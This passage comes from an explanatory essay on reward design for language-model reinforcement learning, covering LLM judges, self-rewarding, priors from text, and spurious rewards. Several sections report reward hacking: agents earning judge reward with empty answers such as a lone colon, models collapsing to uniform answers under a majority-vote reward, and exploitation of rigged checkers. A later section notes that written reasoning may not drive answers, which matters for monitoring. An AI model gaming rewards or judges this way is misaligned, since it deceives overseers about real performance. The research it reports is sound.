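| Choosing a version with the help of the checks | 54.0% | 83.7% |

Choosing between versions gave the highest average score on both sets, though always taking the revision was more consistent. The gain was clear on Claw-Eval (2.0 points out of 100) but could be due to chance on the office tasks (1.2 points). The system made many more model calls than the agent alone, and Feng and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using as many calls.

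When the benchmark's grader preferred one version to another, the checks did not contradict it in 82% of cases on office tasks and 81% on Claw-Eval. Some of the checks may have been built using the same versions, so these figures may be too high for new work. Nobody measured how accurate the language models' labels were, and a wrong label would lead the system to keep a wrong check. Feng and colleagues have not yet used the checks as a reward for reinforcement learning.

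### Does this remove hand-design?

These methods remove much of the programming, and the people who specify the reward may need no technical knowledge, but someone still has to decide what counts as good. Jin and colleagues' table contains nine penalties, much like the weights in Shannon's chess formula. Someone decided that the penalty for a missing core feature should be more than twice the penalty for a missing visual effect.

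Reward Engine goes further by having language models draft the criteria from the user's request. The user still states what they want in the request, and the models have to fill in whatever it leaves out. If all the models omit a requirement, the tests will not reveal the gap.

A language model that judges behaviour uses what it learned in training to fill gaps in its instructions. In NetHack, each player has a pet, and the game score creates an incentive to kill it. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Motif's agents, whose reward came from Llama 2's judgements, did so 33.4% of the time, though this rate varied widely between runs. The researchers had not mentioned pets in the prompt. Llama 2 had learned from human writing and feedback, and the reward reflected how most people feel about killing a pet.

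The prompt can override such preferences. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for agents that engage in combat, the agents killed 150% more monsters. But the message about whether to attack the little dog was also among those that rose most in the ranking. The researchers had not said that the dog was an exception, the same kind of omission that causes trouble in a hand-written reward.

### Where judges go wrong

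Order and length can sway a language model's judgement, whatever the quality of the work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented judges with pairs of similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. A simple remedy is to ask again with the order reversed and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages in NetHack, and Klissarov and colleagues think this may have made Motif's reward worse.

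Agents can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing an answer with a known solution sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. An agent can earn reward for such empty answers without solving anything. The researchers made a judge much more resistant by training it on examples of them labelled as wrong.

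Language models also judge poorly when they lack the relevant facts. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested them on pairs of long answers about general knowledge, science and medicine. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with the relevant document and one without it. Four leading models of the time picked the answer written with the document in only 51% to 58% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Giving them tools to look up evidence raised this to between 53% and 63%. A much smaller model, trained to use such tools, reached 91%.

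These labels assume that the answer written with the document is always better, and the trained judge had been trained on pairs made the same way. It averaged about 79% on two other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.1's result on the medical questions is still striking, because it chose the document-based answer only 33% of the time. Something must have made the other answer look better.

A language model's judgements can also become outdated during training. Klissarov and colleagues (2025) tried to encourage exploration in NetHack by changing the prompt instead of counting repeated messages. Performance collapsed when they collected all the comparisons before training, probably because early comparisons did not cover later play, as in *Pong*. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented the collapse, provided the reward could also depend on earlier events.

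### When a model rewards itself

The danger is greater if the same model produces the answers and judges them. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. If five of the eight give the same wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. The model could get the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

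*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) reports this outcome. At first, training on majority answers improved the model's accuracy about as much as training on correct solutions. With longer training, accuracy collapsed as the model learned to give consistent answers regardless of the problem. Stopping early helped, as did taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model.

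Another remedy is to tie the reward to something the model did not write. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models for creative writing without a judge. After the model reasons and writes its answer, the system measures the probability the model then assigns to a reference answer to the same request. The main part of the reward is the share of other attempts that made the reference less probable than this one did. With 16 attempts, one that beats 12 of the other 15 earns 0.8. A second part rewards moments of reconsideration, marked by words such as "wait", that make the reference more probable. Each additional moment adds less reward, which discourages padding.

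This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mostly writing benchmarks from 18.5 to 41.0. The method needs a good reference for every request, and it may undervalue an excellent answer that differs from the reference. Jiang and colleagues used language models to score the writing benchmarks, so the biases they removed from training could still have affected their results.

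## Prior knowledge from text in place of blind exploration

When a language model judges an agent's behaviour, the model's knowledge shapes the reward. That knowledge can instead guide what the agent tries. The reward can then stay rare, like one given only for winning a chess game, because the agent reaches it often enough to learn.

An agent that guessed among four doors at each of ten junctions needed about a million attempts to earn its first reward. Suppose the reward stays the same but a language model now picks the doors, and what it has read lets it choose the right one 80% of the time. It passes all ten junctions in about one attempt in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%). If GRPO compares attempts in groups of eight, about 60% of the groups contain both a success and a failure, which the method needs in order to learn.

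Errors still compound on longer routes, though. On a route with 50 junctions, the same model would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raised its accuracy at each junction to 95%, it would succeed about once in 13.

### Yao's argument for priors

*The Second Half* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, argues that an agent's priors, meaning what it knows before training starts, may matter more than anything else in reinforcement learning. Yao says the field's other two parts are the algorithm by which the agent learns and the environment in which it acts. He says researchers spent decades on algorithms while nearly all their agents started from scratch.

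OpenAI first focused on environments. It built a standard collection of games, then tried to turn the internet and the computer into games. Its agents did well at *Dota* and at controlling a robot hand, but OpenAI never came close to building an agent that could use a computer, and agents trained in one domain were no use in another. Yao thinks the agents lacked general knowledge from text, which became available with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

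That knowledge was not enough by itself. In 2019 Yao built CALM, an agent based on a pretrained language model, to play text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. CALM needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. People do far better at a game they have never seen, which Yao attributes to their ability to think before they act.

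He even suggests that the algorithm may now be the most trivial part. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Nie and colleagues, where changing the rule for weighting answers made a very large difference. The experiments fit his point about priors better, since both rules were applied to a model that could already solve a quarter of the problems.

If the recipe works as widely as Yao believes, the harder job is deciding what to train agents to do and how to measure it. He points out that tests usually score an agent on separate tasks, without a person involved. In practice, a customer-service agent has to talk to the customer throughout, and a programmer gets better at a company's code by working on it for months.

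### Why it helps to reason before acting

A command such as "open chest 3 with key 1" rarely appears in ordinary text, so a language model has little basis for preferring it to "go to cabinet 2". But many stories mention that a person in danger needs a weapon and that people lock valuable things away. In Yao's example, an agent that first writes down these thoughts has a reason to unlock the chest.

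Thinking before acting can help a model by connecting an unfamiliar decision to something it has read about often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model picks the right command 5% of the time without thinking. If it has a useful thought 80% of the time, and picks the right command 90% of the time after having that thought, its chance of success is at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

Yao treats reasoning as an action that leaves the outside world unchanged. In classical theory, adding such actions should make learning harder. He compares the problem to choosing between two boxes, one empty and one containing $1 million. A random choice earns $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces the average to zero. An untrained agent that could write any text before acting would face the same problem. A pretrained model avoids it by giving most of its probability to text that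 makes sense. Yao admits he can't fully explain why reasoning works so well.

A model's written reasoning may also have little effect on its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's predicted answers changed when its reasoning was cut short at different points. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make the answers depend on the reasoning. A developer who wants to monitor the model through its reasoning may therefore need a separate reward for reasoning that affects the answer.

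### Letting a language model guide the search

Some methods use a language model to suggest what an agent should practise. In ELLM (Du et al.), the model takes a description of the agent's situation and proposes goals, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching one. OMNI uses a language model to pick interesting tasks from those the agent can make progress on, so that the agent doesn't spend its time on trivial variations of tasks it can already do. Both methods still rely on the language model to determine what is worth doing, at least during practice.

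Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, kept the game's own reward and looked for the best way to add knowledge from text. On a text adventure called *Detective*, the obvious approaches all had problems:

| Use of the language model | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Choosing commands directly | It picked commands that sounded sensible but did not plan ahead |
| Choosing commands, with training on the game's reward | Rare rewards gave an erratic learning signal |
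| Predicting what the game would do next | Predicting words did not carry over to predicting the effects of actions |
| Turning descriptions into numbers for another network | It improved steadily, then levelled off |

PriorZero gives prediction and planning to a second network, called a world model, which learns from playing the game. Before each move, the system searches ahead much as AlphaZero does. The language model influences only the first move of the search, where the starting probability of each command *a* is

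P(a) = (1 − α) × world model's probability + α × language model's probability

with α set to 0.5 in training. Suppose the world model gives opening a chest a probability of 2% and the language model gives it 60%. The search starts at 31%, so it will probably look at the chest early. If the world model then predicts that nothing good follows, the search turns to other commands.

The language model has to describe the situation without recommending anything before it rates the commands. Xiong and colleagues added this rule because a model that has already chosen a command tends to invent reasons for it. They also train the language model on the world model's value estimates, so it gets feedback on each command instead of only when the game awards points.

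In two of the four games tested, *Acorncourt* and *Omniquest*, PriorZero reached high scores substantially earlier than UniZero, the same kind of system without a language model. In *Zork1*, which takes more than 300 steps and offers over 50 commands at each, PriorZero finished with a higher score. In *Detective*, UniZero learned well at first and PriorZero overtook it later, so the prior did not speed up learning in every game.

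These savings are in game steps, and the language model writes an analysis before each step, so they do not translate directly into savings in computation. Every system also chose from a list of valid commands that the test software supplied, which removes much of the exploration that a person typing commands would have to do.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the simple answer check

In mathematics, a model's strong prior knowledge from text made a simple reward sufficient. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned reward mainly for final answers that a program could confirm were correct.

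Nobody wrote rewards for useful intermediate steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how effective reasoning patterns emerged and grew stronger during training without developers programming them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the best-known example, the "aha moment" when a model begins to reflect on its own work.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that open projects on coding and visual problems usually start with a model that can already follow instructions, because training directly on a pretrained model is unstable and less effective.

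### Does the reward teach anything new?

Yue and colleagues asked whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. They gave the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

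1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose a test has two problems (the numbers are invented):

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

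Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

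Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On a grade-school test, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the original model would have been fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

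A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method known as distillation, outperformed the original model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested stayed within what the model could already do.

The conclusion depends on how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limited their tests to numbers of attempts that people could realistically run. But even 256 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one, and a robot that breaks a vase on its first attempt can't undo the damage by trying again.

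A model can also gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at small steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the proof once in about 170,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practicing the steps separately raises the success rate on each to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this argument with theory and experiments, and reports that training on solvable sub-tasks let a model construct complex solutions that had been absent from the original model.

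*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go further than Yue and colleagues found. It agrees with them about the usual method, which has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, so that the model begins to solve problems it previously could not. *POPE* found little benefit from simply mixing in easier problems, so the easier problems in a curriculum presumably have to teach skills that the harder ones need.

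By 2026 there was good evidence on both sides, but for different kinds of training. Rewarding final answers on a fixed set of problems often just makes a model's existing skills more reliable, while training that builds up from solvable parts can take it beyond the skills it already has. Most of these experiments used small open models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

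### When random rewards raised the score

One result suggests that the content of the reward sometimes hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. According to the abstract, its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones.

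They attribute this partly to a limit that GRPO places on each update. With a common setting, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the likely token has more room to rise, so training strengthens habits the model already has. This model often reasoned in program code without running it, a habit that happened to correlate with correct answers.

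The effect does not carry over to most other models. Even for Qwen, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found that a prompt containing irrelevant text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the standard prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting starting scores that differed from official or standardised results. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it.

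The model may also have seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly made calculation problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

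Memorised test problems may not fully explain why random rewards can help. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the limit on updates makes a model's answers more predictable under random rewards, but that predictability alone does not improve the answers. They also propose a theory of how such rewards could help on problems the model has not memorised. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of a model, trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, changed by different amounts. It suggests that random rewards help when the model can already produce useful behaviour and the prompt brings that behaviour out.

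Gupta and Joshi (2026) regard the explanation as unsettled in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They also describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions used to train Qwen2.5-7B. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. When half were reversed, the model learned nothing. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% were wrong, so a reward good enough for one starting model may ruin another.

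A higher test score doesn't prove that a model learned from its reward. Researchers can check whether it did by training the same model with random rewards, testing it on new problems and repeating the comparison on another family of models.

### Can there be prior knowledge without a goal?

Sutton rejects the idea that a language model supplies prior knowledge. When Patel suggested it to him in 2025, he answered that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth to compare it with. In his view, a system trained only to imitate text has no goal, and so no standard for checking its beliefs.

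Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that developers can supply the standard for success later. A model that has imitated human solutions can attempt new problems, and developers can use an automatic check to reward the attempts that work. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Patel says would have been impossible if the models had started from scratch. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone not to boil milk because people will eventually drink it cold.

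For tasks with a reliable check, this seems a good answer, and Sutton had already accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. The model can draw on text to decide what to try, and the check shows whether it worked. But people still supply the check and choose the tasks. Patel himself, summarising Sutton's position, describes the training environments as playgrounds furnished by humans.

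Sutton also worries that human knowledge tends to hold a field back. He told Patel that starting with it need not be harmful, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and fall behind those whose methods learn from experience. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which outplayed the earlier AlphaGo, a program that had learned from human games. Patel, however, argues that AlphaGo was already better than any person, so learning from human games had not stopped it from surpassing them.

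Go also suits learning without human examples, because an agent can learn from self-play. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His main complaint there was that language models' weights stop changing once people start to use them.

### Where text is thin or misleading

Some tasks have no useful text. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what to teach it, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could start without their help. Details of daily life can be just as hard to find in text. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like, which may differ from what most people like.

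*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially rare when a model has not encountered a subject or style of reasoning before. The model is then doing something close to random guessing.

Misleading text can be worse than none. Suppose the model still picks the right door 80% of the time at most junctions, but only 1% of the time at some junctions where everything it has read points to a wrong door. The table shows the average number of attempts before the first success, including one for an agent that follows the model half the time and guesses at random otherwise.

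| Misleading junctions out of ten | Follows the model | Half model, half random | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 630 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 745 | 2,500 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 41,000 | 1,048,576 |

With three misleading junctions, the model does worse than random guessing. Adding some randomness makes the agent do much worse when the model is right but protects it when the model is wrong. An agent that can remember which doors failed would do better still, as would one like PriorZero that learns how its world works and can depart from what the text suggests.

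A model's prior also affects which flaws in a reward it discovers. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which researchers deliberately made the checker accept wrong answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much extra reward the word brought.
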